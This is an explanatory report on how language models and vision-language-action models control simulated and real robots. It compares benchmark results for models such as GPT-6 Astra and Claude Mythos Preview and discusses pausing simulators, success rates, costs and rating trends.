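The clearest recent gain in models' use of images without tools is on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.0% and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%. Without the pictures, GPT-6 Astra's score falls by 47 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol's could fall by at most 30, so at least 17 of the 23.6 points gained depend on the pictures. Some of that may come from better inference from what is visible rather than better perception, since 41% of the models' failures on this test involved things that the picture only implied.

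Much of models' high scores on medical multiple-choice tests comes from knowledge of language and of how people write questions, and most of Claude Fable 5's jump on tangles and mazes comes from code. The gains on floor plans and screen tasks are real improvements in what agents can do, but an unknown share of them comes from background knowledge and tools rather than sight.

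## Robot control in simulation

A model that can interpret a photo of a kitchen may still be unable to move anything in it. Researchers usually test movement in simulation first, where software computes how a robot arm, a plate and a table would behave. They can give every model the same starting position and run thousands of attempts without breaking anything. The results depend heavily on how much of the movement the model, rather than other software, has to work out.

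### How a VLA turns pictures and words into movement

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a widely used VLA, or vision-language-action model, from the company Physical Intelligence. Suppose someone asks a wheeled robot with two arms to put away the dishes. The model takes in the request, the camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. It first writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates movements for that subtask:

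p(a, s | o, r) = p(s | o, r) × p(a | o, s)

Here r is the request, o is the camera and joint sensor data, s is the subtask and a is the movements. The last factor doesn't include r, so the request affects the movements only through the subtask. If the model picks the wrong subtask, the robot may still carry it out skillfully. Black and colleagues report that the model sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away.

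The model plans its movements in chunks of commands. In the single-arm version examined in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a chunk has 50 commands of seven numbers each: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. Physical Intelligence's household robots need 18 or 19 numbers per command because they have two arms, a moving base and a lift. These robots carry out 50 commands a second, so a chunk of 50 lasts one second.

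RT-2 produced its commands one token at a time. π0.5 generates a whole chunk at once by a method called flow matching, which starts from random numbers. During training, software mixes a demonstrated chunk a with random noise ω:

x = τ × a + (1 − τ) × ω

where τ is between 0 and 1. The network receives x and learns to estimate the difference between the noise and the demonstration. When the robot is working, there is no demonstration, so the model starts with pure noise and uses its estimates to turn the noise into a usable chunk in ten steps. If one of the numbers starts at −0.4 and should be 0.8, perfect estimates would raise it by 0.12 at each step. Simple controllers then drive the joints toward their targets. The robots have no separate collision detection, so only the model's own choices keep an arm from hitting a cupboard door.

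A VLA learns mainly by imitation. Training adjusts its weights to make the demonstrated movement more probable, given what the robot sensed at the time. π0.5 learned from about 400 hours of recordings of wheeled robots doing chores in about 100 homes, but these made up only 2.4% of the examples in its first training phase. The rest came from sources such as other robots and the web.

Black and colleagues trained versions of their model on 3 to 104 locations, keeping the amount of data the same, to test how much variety matters. In mock homes that were new to the robot, scores on four chores generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained in the test homes themselves. Removing the data from other robots lowered the scores significantly, while removing the web data mainly hurt performance when a request named an unfamiliar kind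 of object. Even the fully trained model had persistent trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles.

### From joint torques to "walk forward"

A general-purpose model has usually had no such training, so engineers have to decide what kind of command it will give the robot. The main control interfaces form a rough ladder, with the most detailed commands at the bottom:

| Control interface | What the language model supplies | What other software does |
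|---|---|---|
| Commands to a walking policy | A speed and a direction | Moves the legs and keeps the robot upright |
| Review of a VLA's proposals | A decision to accept, change or replace each movement | Proposes the movements |
| Controller code | A program that reads the sensors and sets the motors | Runs the program at full speed |
| Gripper positions | Where the hand should go and whether it should close | Works out the joint movements |
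| Joint torques | The turning force for every motor | Almost nothing |

In robotics, a policy is anything that turns observations into actions, and a pretrained policy has already learned to do so. With controller code, unlike the other interfaces, the model finishes its work before the program runs. The program can react within milliseconds, but it can't query the model if something unexpected happens.

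### Anthropic's tests of twelve models

Berman and colleagues tested twelve models on all of these interfaces, and also had models train their own controllers by trial and error. The simulations included a balancing pendulum, a hopping robot, a pinball game invented for the study, a four-legged robot with 12 joints (the Unitree Go2), a humanoid with 29 joints (the Unitree G1) and a seven-jointed arm in a kitchen. They ran 35 trials for most combinations of model and test.

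Legged robots were very hard to control at the lowest level. Claude Opus 4.6 could keep the four-legged robot balanced by setting its motors directly, but couldn't make it stand up. Controller code worked better, and programs written by three Claude models balanced the robot for nearly two seconds. When the starting positions included lying on its back, Opus 4.6 never got it to its feet. No model got the humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position, although newer Claude models were better at balancing it when it was upright.

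In the kitchen tests, the models sent commands to move a gripper and received new images and force readings after each one. Each model tried 40 tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove, five times each. Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5% (11 of 200 attempts), with Claude Mythos Preview scoring highest. Newer models often got further before failing. For example, Opus 4.6 was much more likely than Opus 4 to reach the right object and grasp it.

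Part of the difficulty was locating things precisely. On ten of the tasks, Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32% when it could place a cursor on the gripper camera's image and read the object and distance at that point. Depth maps made little difference. On walking tasks, a compass reading helped more overall than extra views of the scene. The cursor and compass gave the models specific spatial information that they had trouble extracting from the images.

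Scores were much higher with pretrained policies. In one experiment, a vision-language-action model called MolmoAct proposed each movement of the kitchen arm, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. Every language model did far better this way than with direct control, but still substantially worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview, the best at direct control, fell further below MolmoAct's score than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did because it overrode too many good proposals.

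The researchers then added three tasks on which MolmoAct always failed. Several language models scored higher than MolmoAct on these tasks, but only Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant portion of its attempts. Older Claude models accepted MolmoAct's proposals about as often as before, even though the proposals were now bad.

A simple formula shows why the same supervisor can help in one test and hurt in another. Suppose a VLA succeeds at a rate v. Its supervisor spoils a share k of the attempts that would have succeeded and rescues a share r of those that would have failed. The combined success rate is

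v × (1 − k) + (1 − v) × r

As a made-up example, if k, the share of successes spoiled, is 20% and r, the share of failures rescued, is 30%, a VLA that succeeds 90% of the time drops to 75%. It has few failures to rescue, so it loses more successes than it gains. A VLA that succeeds 10% of the time rises to 35%.

At the highest level of control, the models steered the four-legged robot by sending speed and turn commands to a pretrained walking policy. Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 on eleven navigation tasks, including mazes and returning to a starting point. In one task, the models had to plan a whole route from a map before the robot moved. The models improved with practice on a short L-shaped hallway, but neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 ever finished a harder course, even after 20 practice runs.

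Anthropic also combined most of the results into one score, which rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview. The tasks, prompts and scoring code were the same for every model, so the increase is good evidence of progress. The progress was uneven, with the most consistent gains on the interfaces where pretrained software handled the difficult physics.

### GPT-6 Astra with and without a VLA

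*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (September 2026), by a team at the Chinese robotics company Galbot, tested a newer model in simulation. GPT-6 Astra controlled robots directly, by setting gripper or joint targets, and also worked with π0.5. In the combined system for arms with grippers, π0.5 proposed 50 commands at a time, and Astra either let the robot carry out the first 1 to 15 or substituted its own short correction.

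| Test | Astra alone | Astra with π0.5 | π0.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo: ten two-armed tasks | 13 of 50 (26%) | 24 of 50 (48%) | 15.7%, from published results |
| RoboLab: ten one-armed tasks, mostly pick-and-place | 49 of 50 (98%) | 46 of 50 (92%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| RoboCasa: 15 tasks for an arm on a moving base | 25 of 75 (33%) | 29 of 75 (39%) | 17 of 75 (23%) |

π0.5 had trained on the RoboDojo tasks but not on those in RoboLab, which helps explain why it was a useful partner in one and not in the other. The combined system folded clothes successfully in all five attempts, compared with two for Astra alone. On a simpler sorting task, Astra succeeded five times alone and only three times with π0.5.

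RoboCasa shows the effect of training more directly. On five tasks that combined skills in ways absent from π0.5's training, π0.5 succeeded once in 25 attempts, Astra 14 times and the combined system nine times. But π0.5 did better at setting up a mug at a coffee machine, succeeding in three of five attempts, while Astra and the combined system failed every time.

Each system made only five attempts per task. If the 50 attempts on RoboDojo were independent, the combined system's true lead over Astra alone, measured at 22 points, could plausibly be from 4 to 40 points. The attempts come from just ten tasks, so the real uncertainty is greater. The difference between the same two systems on RoboCasa could easily be due to chance. The 98% on RoboLab needs a qualification because the team allowed Astra repeat attempts and raised the limit on decisions for two of its runs, while the other policies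 each contributed their first five runs per task.

Two larger studies support the result for Astra alone on RoboDojo. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran each of the benchmark's 42 tasks 50 times, and Astra succeeded in 22.5% of the 2,100 attempts. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave Astra demonstrations and ran each task ten times, and it succeeded in 26.9% of attempts. Neither study tested Astra with π0.5, so there is no comparable check on the 48% result for the two together.

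Zhang and colleagues also provide the clearest evidence of recent progress. With the same interface and rules, GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 0.9% of attempts. Astra's average was higher than that of all 40 specialized policies on the benchmark's public leaderboard, although the language models received extra written descriptions of the tasks. Astra succeeded in 31% of attempts at open-ended tasks, where the robot had to interpret an instruction or image, but in only 4% of attempts at tasks that needed precision. It built a tower of blocks in 2% of attempts, compared with 79% for the best specialized policy. In one attempt, it knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block.

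Zhou and colleagues designed tasks with simple instructions but demanding geometry, in which the robot had to turn and move an object at the same time. Without demonstrations, Astra succeeded in 11.1% of attempts. On five tasks that depend on touch, success rose from 14% with cameras alone to 30% when the model also received pictures from the touch sensors, and to 50% when it received the same forces written as numbers.

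Controlling a robotic hand was harder still. The Galbot team placed a cylinder in a simulated hand and asked Astra to keep turning it at a set speed. Astra usually kept hold of the cylinder but barely turned it. The cylinder was at the right angle 0.5% of the time, compared with 77% for a controller trained for that task. Turning an object requires some fingers to let go and move while the others support it.

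In the walking test, Astra had to describe the whole body's motion to a low-level controller, which then tried to follow it. Each half-second of motion took 1,625 numbers, including the positions and speeds of 29 joints. Astra made five attempts at one obstacle course. It fell on the first, made little or no progress on the next three, and was 6.5 meters from the goal when the fifth ended after 30 seconds. By then it had received notes on its earlier attempts and an example of walking from another course. PASSAGE, a specialized system, reached the goal in 13 seconds using the same low-level controller.

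Galbot has a commercial interest in these comparisons because it builds robots, and some of the study's contributors also helped create PASSAGE. But the study reports many results that don't favor specialized software, including Astra's better score without π0.5 on RoboLab. The walking comparison most needs repeating by another group because it used only one course.

### Stopping the clock

On its last walking attempt, Astra made 250 decisions and took an average of 39.86 seconds for each. PASSAGE needed about 0.08 seconds to plan. Astra's 30 seconds of movement took about 2 hours and 46 minutes of computing, and the simulator paused during each decision until the next command arrived.

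Anthropic also paused the simulator in its pendulum tests and when models controlled legged robots directly. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, while current models without reasoning produce one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The models are therefore 200 to 400 times too slow. Without the pause, they would have failed whatever commands they chose.

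When a simulation pauses while the model chooses each command, success doesn't show that the model could control a real legged robot, which would fall over during the wait. No model in Anthropic's study could make the humanoid stand up even with unlimited time between commands, so slowness doesn't explain the failure, and faster computers alone wouldn't solve the problem.

The pause matters more when the robot or its surroundings would have moved during it. Anthropic let the simulator run during its kitchen tests because a plate on a counter stays where it is for 40 seconds and an arm on a fixed base doesn't need to balance. Delay in these tests mostly makes the robot slow. On a conveyor belt, or with a person nearby, the scene may have changed by the time the model responds to its last image.

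Simulators can also provide information that a real home doesn't, such as whether a task is complete. In the Galbot team's RoboDojo tests, the simulator could report that a task was incomplete, and Astra could then continue. Zhou and colleagues gave Astra a tool that checked for completion. A robot in a home would have to judge this for itself, and Astra sometimes gets it wrong. In one Galbot test without such help, Astra reported that an egg was upright when it was lying on its side.

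### Whose autonomy is it?

When Astra and π0.5 complete a task without human help, we can credit the combined system with that ability, but it is much harder to say how much of it comes from the language model. Zhou and colleagues make this point about combined systems in general, and they excluded VLAs from their own tests so that they could measure the general-purpose model separately.

The Galbot team counted which model supplied each movement. On RoboDojo, 85.6% of the steps followed π0.5's proposals, and Astra generated or corrected the other 14.4%. These shares don't measure each model's contribution to success, because a correction lasting a fifth of a second may save an attempt by moving the gripper to the right object, while π0.5 might have carried out hundreds of the accepted steps just as well alone. Astra also had to review the proposals it left unchanged, and the combined system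 still used 55% as many tokens as Astra did alone.

The low-level controller can also account for much of a score. In another set of tests, Astra chose speeds and directions for a humanoid while pretrained controllers moved its body. Astra scored 849 on a walking task with a pass mark of 700. When the team ran the walking controller from a fixed script, it scored 706, and changing the rhythm of its steps raised that to 747. The robot could therefore pass without a language model making any decisions. Astra's higher score came with further adjustments to posture and starting speed, so the model doesn't account for all of the difference between 747 and 849.

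A fair test would run each component alone and then the combined system, all from the same starting positions. The RoboCasa experiment did this, but the RoboDojo experiment did it only for Astra alone and the combined system, and took π0.5's score from published results. Another useful test would replace the language model with a simple rule, such as asking π0.5 for a new proposal whenever the gripper closes on nothing. If that rule produced most of the gain, the language model's judgment would explain little of it.

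For safety, it is often right to test the language model and the controller together, because that is how people will use them. Berman and colleagues warn that testing a language model alone will understate what it can do with a competent controller. For example, a model that can't make a humanoid robot take a step may be able to send one across a room if the manufacturer supplies a "walk forward" command.

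## Trials on real robots

A simulator can wait 40 seconds for a command and start each new attempt with a clean table. Researchers have to test a model on physical machines to find out how much it depends on such conditions. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, an October 2026 study led by the Chinese AI company SenseTime, is especially useful because its researchers tested GPT-6 Astra on both 12 simulated benchmarks and eight real robots.

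### Notes, code and extra steps

The SenseTime-led team gave Astra the recorded demonstrations that developers normally use to train a specialized policy, but did not change its weights. The model studied the demonstrations for each task (ten per task for most of RoboDojo) and wrote a package of instructions, sample movements, pictures, short programs and recovery procedures. The researchers froze this package before testing. Each test began in a new session that had the package but no information from other tests. The model adapted the stored movements instead of replaying them. In one task, it kept a demonstrated two-handed grip but corrected for a work surface at a different height.

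The researchers recorded results at each benchmark's official step limit and, on most benchmarks, also let the model continue to ten times that limit. The model continued from where it was, so it had to deal with anything it had already dropped or knocked over.

| Simulated benchmark | Best earlier result | Astra, official limit | Astra, up to 10 times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long++ (sequences of skills) | 82.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
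| LIBERO-PRO (altered tabletop tasks) | 92.6% | 98.3% | 99.3% |
| LIBERO-Ultra-Long (longer sequences) | 44.0% | 82.2% | 98.9% |
| DexJoCo (robotic hands) | 40.3% | 78.2% | 87.3% |
| RoboLab (no demonstrations available) | 42.9% | 57.1% | 69.2% |
| RoboDojo (two arms) | 31.4% | 27.6% | 81.9% |
| Bench2Dex (two arms with hands) | 25.5% | 25.6% | 61.5% |
| BEHAVIOR (household chores) | 14.8% | 37.0% | Not extended |

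Within the official step limit, Astra scores close to the maximum on LIBERO-Long++ and LIBERO-PRO, but it needs extra steps to do so on LIBERO-Ultra-Long. Its advantage on RoboDojo and Bench2Dex comes entirely from the extra steps. They helped most on RoboDojo's precision tasks, where the success rate rose from 15% to 87.5%, because a robot that misses a slot can line up the part again.

The demonstrations helped too. In a separate comparison at RoboDojo's official limit, Astra's average success rate over five groups of tasks was 15.6% alone and 29.7% with the prepared package. The rate rose to 54.2% when π0.5, the VLA, also proposed movements for Astra to review. Without the package, adding π0.5 raised success from 15.6% to 25.8%. This supports the Galbot team's finding that the two models do better together on RoboDojo, although the gain was about half what Galbot measured on ten tasks.

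Astra needs a great deal of computing. It took 55 minutes of computing on average for the 8 to 76 seconds of movement that the official RoboDojo limits allow. With the extended limit, an average attempt took more than three and a half hours and 38.6 million tokens, or about $39 by the researchers' rule of thumb of a dollar per million tokens. Even with the extended limit, Astra failed all five attempts at a task that involved storing a laptop and hanging up headphones, using nearly 19 hours of computing per attempt. In one attempt, it had already hung up the headphones but pulled them off the stand when it went back to adjust an earcup.

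### Eight robots without demonstrations

On the real robots, Astra received the instruction and camera images but no demonstrations. For most robots it also received technical facts such as joint limits, and for some, advice written by people, for example about where to grip a cup. Trials normally had a limit of 60 minutes, and a person judged the physical result.

| Robot | Successes and time per trial |
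|---|---|
| Franka 3, one arm | Stacking blocks: 6 of 6 (7–11 min)<br>Folding a garment: 2 of 4 (10–15 min)<br>Inserting a plug: 0 of 3 (9–16 min) |
| Franka Panda, one arm | Stacking tape rolls: 3 of 3 (10 min)<br>Folding a towel: 2 of 2 (20 min)<br>Folding a cloth: 1 of 2 (failure 9 min, success 196 min)<br>Inserting a plug: 0 of 5 (7–37 min) |
| AgileX PiPER, one arm | Nesting containers: 3 of 3 (15–24 min)<br>Folding clothes: 3 of 3 (32–60 min)<br>Inserting a plug: 0 of 3 (7–14 min) |
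| AgileX Piper, two arms | Twelve tabletop tasks: 14 of 14 (6–21 min) |
| Tianji M6S, two arms with robotic hands | Grasping a toy with Astra's own code: 0 of 3 (60 min)<br>Grasping a toy with a human-written script: 3 of 3 (9–26 min)<br>Grasping a bottle with a human-written script: 1 of 3 (29–56 min) |
| Galaxea R1 Pro, two arms on a wheeled base | Six tabletop tasks: 9 of 9 (6–43 min)<br>Finding a washing machine and pressing a button: 2 of 2 (41–52 min)<br>Collecting flowers: 0 of 2 (60 min) |
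| AgileX Tracer, wheeled base with an arm | Navigation and search: 9 of 23 (0.2–8.3 min) |
| Unitree G1, humanoid | Picking up a toy and dropping it on the table: 2 of 3 (75 and 88 min for the successes)<br>Walking to a table: 3 of 3 (8–13 min) |

Astra got perfect scores on tabletop tasks with the two-armed Piper and the Galaxea robot, but these scores count only the runs the researchers chose to report, and they present the Piper runs as demonstrations. The scores show that Astra can do these tasks, but not how reliably it does them.

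By the researchers' count, Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 trials that involved picking up and placing rigid objects, but in none of 11 attempts to insert a plug. With so few trials, the true success rate could be as low as 73% for rigid objects and as high as 28% for plugs, but the difference is still too large to be chance.

The plug trials failed for several reasons. On the Panda, Astra gripped the plug without checking whether the angle would allow insertion. On the PiPER, the pins and socket were hard to see, and the arm couldn't reach a position that would have given a better view. During one Panda trial, Astra detected that each push was moving the plug less, drew back 2.2 millimeters and reported that it couldn't verify the insertion. The report was accurate, but by then the trial had used 10.6 million tokens, which cost about $11.

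A second arm can sometimes solve the problem of a blocked view. When a single arm held a flower over a vase, the opening was out of its wrist camera's view, and the flower ended up beside the vase. On the two-armed Piper, Astra moved the free arm until its camera had a view of the opening, then put the flower in. People recording demonstrations can usually see the table themselves, so they rarely move a robot's camera this way, and a VLA trained on their recordings has few examples to learn from. Astra did this without being shown how, although this was only one successful run.

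Some successes were incomplete or involved human help. The washing machine trials counted as successes because the robot pressed the "Warm" button, but the wash cycle never started. The researchers blame the machine, which requires someone to press Start soon after Warm and showed an unexpected fault code in one of the runs. With the Tianji hands, Astra could grasp the toy only with scripts written by a person, and its one success with the bottle came after a person gave it advice in the final ten minutes.

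On the humanoid, Astra chose when to turn and how long to walk, while the manufacturer's controller moved the legs. The instruction was to stop about 10 centimeters from a table without touching it. In one run, Astra shortened its bursts of walking from 0.8 to 0.15 seconds as the robot got closer. In all three runs, it stopped an estimated 15 to 20 centimeters away to avoid contact, a sensible reading of the instruction. On the Tracer, which had no map or collision detection, Astra sometimes lost track of where it was or forgot that it had already reached the goal area.

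People supervised all of these trials closely. An operator held an emergency stop throughout, and in the Panda trials, a person approved every movement before the arm made it. The researchers therefore gave Astra very little autonomy, whatever the trials show about its capability.

### Why a robot can't just try again

A simple model shows why extra attempts are worth so much in simulation. Suppose each try succeeds with probability q, and each failure ends the trial with probability e because something breaks, falls out of reach or triggers a safety stop. If the robot otherwise keeps trying without a time limit, its chance of eventually succeeding is

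q / (q + (1 − q) × e)

In a made-up example, a robot succeeds on 20% of its tries. If failures never end the trial, it is certain to succeed eventually. If 5% of failures end the trial, its chance of success is 83%, and if half of them do, its chance is only 33%. The same skill can therefore give very different scores depending on how often a failure ends the trial.

Many mistakes ended the trial. While folding thin cloth, the Franka 3 halted when its gripper touched the table, and a failed plug insertion usually ended with a collision that stopped the robot. Two of the three plug trials on the PiPER ended with a collision fault in a joint. Astra couldn't recover from such faults. When the humanoid dropped its toy off the table, Astra couldn't get it back because the researchers had locked the robot's legs and waist.

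Long trials also strain the hardware. Both flower-collecting runs on the Galaxea ended when its torso overheated. The robot had put no flowers in the basket in one run and one of four in the other. The finger motors on a Tianji hand stalled under load during repeated grasps, and the attempt stopped at 62°C. Astra had set that limit for itself because it had no direct measure of the load.

The simulated scores are therefore a poor guide to how often a physical robot would succeed, but they are better evidence that Astra can notice and correct a mistake when it gets the chance. It sometimes did this on real robots too. When a bowl moved during the container task, Astra lifted the container, realigned it and finished the job.

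### A kitchen that doesn't wait

The SenseTime-led team also built a simulated one-bedroom apartment in which time passes while the model computes. Astra controlled a two-armed robot there without demonstrations. The requests stated a need, such as breakfast before the resident leaves, and the model had to work out the steps.

In one run, Astra watched an egg through the robot's camera and correctly decided to turn off the burner when the image showed that the egg had set. But each decision took several seconds, and the egg had charred by the time the burner was off, about 90 seconds after the egg had set.

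Other runs failed because Astra focused on the object in the gripper. It opened the refrigerator to put away milk, moved on to carrying fruit, and left the door open for nearly eight minutes. While Astra was moving a book, the robot's elbow pushed a monitor out of place. At an unfamiliar tap, Astra pushed the handle instead of turning it, and kept pushing until the sink overflowed. To get some bacon, it held the refrigerator door open with one arm, but the door blocked the other arm. When it let go to reach inside, the door swung shut.

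A person wouldn't need to be told to close the refrigerator, so these are failures of context-awareness as well as movement. Many benchmarks would miss such failures because they check only whether the goal conditions hold at some moment. BEHAVIOR's bacon task, for example, counts burned bacon as cooked and doesn't require the robot to turn off the stove.

The researchers describe a handful of runs and give no success rate, so the test doesn't show how often such failures happen. It does show that pausing the simulation can hide them, and a faster model would avoid only some of them. The egg needed a quicker decision, but the refrigerator door stayed open for minutes because Astra had moved on to something else.

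### Physical tests by other groups

Three trials per task are enough to show that something is possible, but too few to measure progress. XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, runs each of the 16 tasks in its Ember-0 test 30 times on six two-armed workstations, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. People label dropped grasps and collisions. The tasks include tilting a tray to roll a ball into a bowl and pulling a towel to bring a distant toy within reach.

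GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of 480 trials (about 94), and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of 480 (about 198). Allowing only for sampling error, the true gain is likely between roughly 16 and 27 percentage points. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model to tie a knot in a rope or spread out a T-shirt, tasks that earlier models had failed in all 143 valid attempts. If XDOF used the same harness for both models, these results are strong evidence of rapid progress on physical robots, although the newer model still failed in more than half of its trials.

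Other scores are much higher because the tasks are easier. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes AA-Robotics v0.1, a test the firm previewed in October, as using physical robot arms in its own lab. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported scores of 79 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 78 for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol and 75 for Claude Fable 5.2. The firm is adding harder tasks because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models can now do most of the basic ones. Differences of a few points on such a test are weak evidence of which model is best at controlling a robot.

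Two of those models scored zero for manipulation on Robots' Last Exam, which takes its tasks from jobs such as making milk tea and working a checkout. 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！* (2026) reported the result on November 28, when the benchmark opened to the public with ten workplace scenes. One model scored both 79 and zero within two weeks, which is a good reason to check what the tasks were before drawing conclusions from either score.

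How a model controls the robot also matters on real machines. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, describes tests by the data company Toloka on a two-armed robot. When GPT-6 Astra directed the robot's movements from camera images, it selected the right object in 90% of attempts, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it could only choose from ready-made movements described in text, it succeeded in 25% of attempts at an easier test. In Anthropic's simulations, models did best when other software supplied the movements, so ready-made movements evidently help only if they suit the task. Each attempt with direct control cost about $5, and Toloka had to adapt the set-up for the model's delays.

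RoboDojo also has a version with real robots, where results are much lower than in simulation. The best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks, according to *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) by Playground, a company that ranks robot models. Earlier, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who ran GPT-6 Astra 2,100 times on RoboDojo's simulated tasks, had to halt their real-robot trials because the model's actions were unsafe, the SenseTime-led team notes. A success rate alone wouldn't show this, because missing a cup and driving an arm into the table each count as one failure.

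### A doubling every five weeks

Playground combines many benchmarks, real and simulated, into a single rating for each model or policy. A gap in ratings between two systems, A and B, translates into the odds that A will get the higher score when both take the same benchmark:

odds = 10^((rating of A − rating of B) / 400)

Playground's ratings work much like chess ratings. Their fixed reference is π0, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that led the index in October 2024. π0 is rated about 1,250 and GPT-6.2 Astra 2,051. That gap of about 800 points gives Astra odds of 100 to 1, or a 99% chance, of scoring higher than π0. Playground reports that the leader's odds against π0 doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September.

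These odds don't measure how much better a system is. If π0 completes 5% of the tasks on some benchmark, a rival that always completes 15% is just as certain to beat it as one that completes 95%. The odds also grow quickly as the chance of winning nears 100%. When the chance of beating an old model rises from 95% to 99%, the odds increase fivefold, from about 20 to 1 to about 100 to 1.

The five-week figure also rests on very few events. From GPT-6 Astra's release in early September until mid-November, the leader's odds stayed near 20 to 1, although four systems held the lead. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra then added 281 points in eight days, which multiplied the odds by five. A smooth curve fitted to one flat stretch and two releases is a weak basis for predicting when the next jump will come.

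Playground nevertheless projects that if the pace held for another year, the best system would complete about nine in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo's real robots. Each completed task would take about 3 minutes and cost $12, compared with 30 minutes and $115 now. On the slower two-year trend, the system would complete only about a quarter of the tasks. Over a year, doubling every five weeks multiplies the odds of success by about 1,350, while doubling every five months multiplies them by about five. The projection therefore depends almost entirely on which trend continues, and three months of data isn't enough to determine that.

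The lower projected cost and time come entirely from the higher success rate, not from the robot moving or computing faster. If one attempt in ten succeeds and each completed task costs $115, a single attempt costs about $11.50 and takes about three minutes. Once nine in ten succeed, a completed task needs little more than one attempt on average.

A less dramatic figure from the same report is better evidence because it measures finished tasks rather than wins over an older policy. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then climbed faster, to 43% in the three months to November. Some of the underlying data may be thin, however, because physical trials are slow to run. RoboArena, a real-robot leaderboard where volunteers compare pairs of policies, began flagging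 models that had few trials after some teams failed to complete the evaluations they had agreed to do, according to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*.

### General models or dedicated ones

Roboticists disagree about whether general-purpose models will replace models built for robots. The best argument that they will comes from the SenseTime-led study, in which Astra controlled single arms, robotic hands, wheeled bases and a humanoid without training on any of them. Training a dedicated model normally requires recordings from similar robots, which are slow and expensive to collect. General-purpose models also improve with each release, without any work by the robot's owner.

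Researchers building dedicated models have been trying to overcome the same shortage of data. π0.5 did about as well in unfamiliar mock homes as a version trained in those homes. In October 2026, Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* introduced Dream-1, which the company says can control robots it has never encountered, on new tasks and in new places. Dream-1 is a world action model, which predicts how a scene will change together with the movements that would change it.

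By Playground's figures, a general model uses about $230 of tokens an hour on the hardest RoboDojo tasks, 77 times Dream-1's starting price. But Dream Labs makes its claim for two-armed robots with simple grippers, a much narrower range than the eight machines Astra controlled. A robot that "can start performing tasks" in an unfamiliar kitchen could also have almost any success rate. The SenseTime-led team further objects that when developers test dedicated models in unfamiliar homes, they choose tasks that suit the robot instead of tasks residents need done. The team's own closest equivalent to such a test was in the simulated apartment, where Astra burned the egg. Neither kind of model yet has a convincing record of doing what residents ask in homes it has never seen.

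Specialized models still have an advantage in skilled movement. 雷峰网's *没有全科优秀，具身模型别想进入百万小时* reported that one from the Chinese company 原力灵机 led RoboDojo at the end of August. GPT-6 Astra took first place soon afterward, but by mid-October a specialized policy called Awomo-0.5 had overtaken it in simulation, 30.6% to 23.1%. Awomo-0.5 succeeded in 33.5% of attempts at precision tasks, compared with 4% for Astra. Astra led on open-ended tasks.

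RoboColiseum, another simulated benchmark, gave a similar result. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that four general models beat dedicated policies at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a dedicated policy on tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognized a pan but gripped it awkwardly until the instructions specified holding it by the handles.

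Many researchers therefore favor using both. The SenseTime-led team recommends that a general model decide what to do and leave precise movement to other controllers. Its entry on the RoboDojo leaderboard, which combines Astra, prepared notes and π0.5, succeeded in 49.2% of attempts, well ahead of both Astra's original entry and Awomo-0.5. Toropov suggests combining code written by a language model with a trained policy. But every additional check by the large model takes time and money. Astra used about twice as many tokens with notes and π0.5 as with notes alone.

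The two kinds of model may also be becoming more alike. Playground compared 21 language models and found that those with better coding scores usually controlled robots better too, but GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 did far better than their coding scores predicted. General intelligence scores didn't explain the difference. Playground's explanation is that the developers have begun training these models specifically for robot use, though its public results can't confirm this. If so, part of the recent improvement came from specialized training that general models were supposed to make unnecessary, and that part may not carry over to robots and tasks the training left out.

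## Experiments on adapting to new conditions

Researchers can test a system's adaptability by changing the task after training and running the system again. If it still succeeds, it may have had broad training, or it may have learned about the change while in use. A system can learn while in use in three ways, which differ in how long it retains what it learns and who has to act for the learning to happen.

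### Three routes to learning after release

Suppose an office robot meets a coffee machine whose button works only if someone holds it down for two seconds.

With in-context learning, the robot's model presses the button, receives an image showing that nothing happened, and tries holding the button longer, all without human intervention. Its weights stay the same, but the failed press is now part of its input and affects what it does next. The model loses this information when the session ends or the harness drops that part of the history.

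An agent can keep what it learns for longer by saving it as notes or code. It writes "hold for two seconds" in a file, or saves a short program that does this, and later sessions start with that file. No engineer has to act at the time, but someone must already have built a harness that stores and reloads files. The agent also has to write down the right lesson. People can read, correct or delete what it wrote.

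Further training changes the model's weights. Engineers usually collect recordings of the button, train the model on them, test the result and send it to every robot. The lesson then takes up no room in the model's input, but people can't read it directly from the weights. Software can also do this training by itself. ARC Prize's design paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that contestants in 2024 used test-time training, in which a program briefly trains the model on each new puzzle's examples before it answers. The method scored 53.5% on a private set of puzzles.

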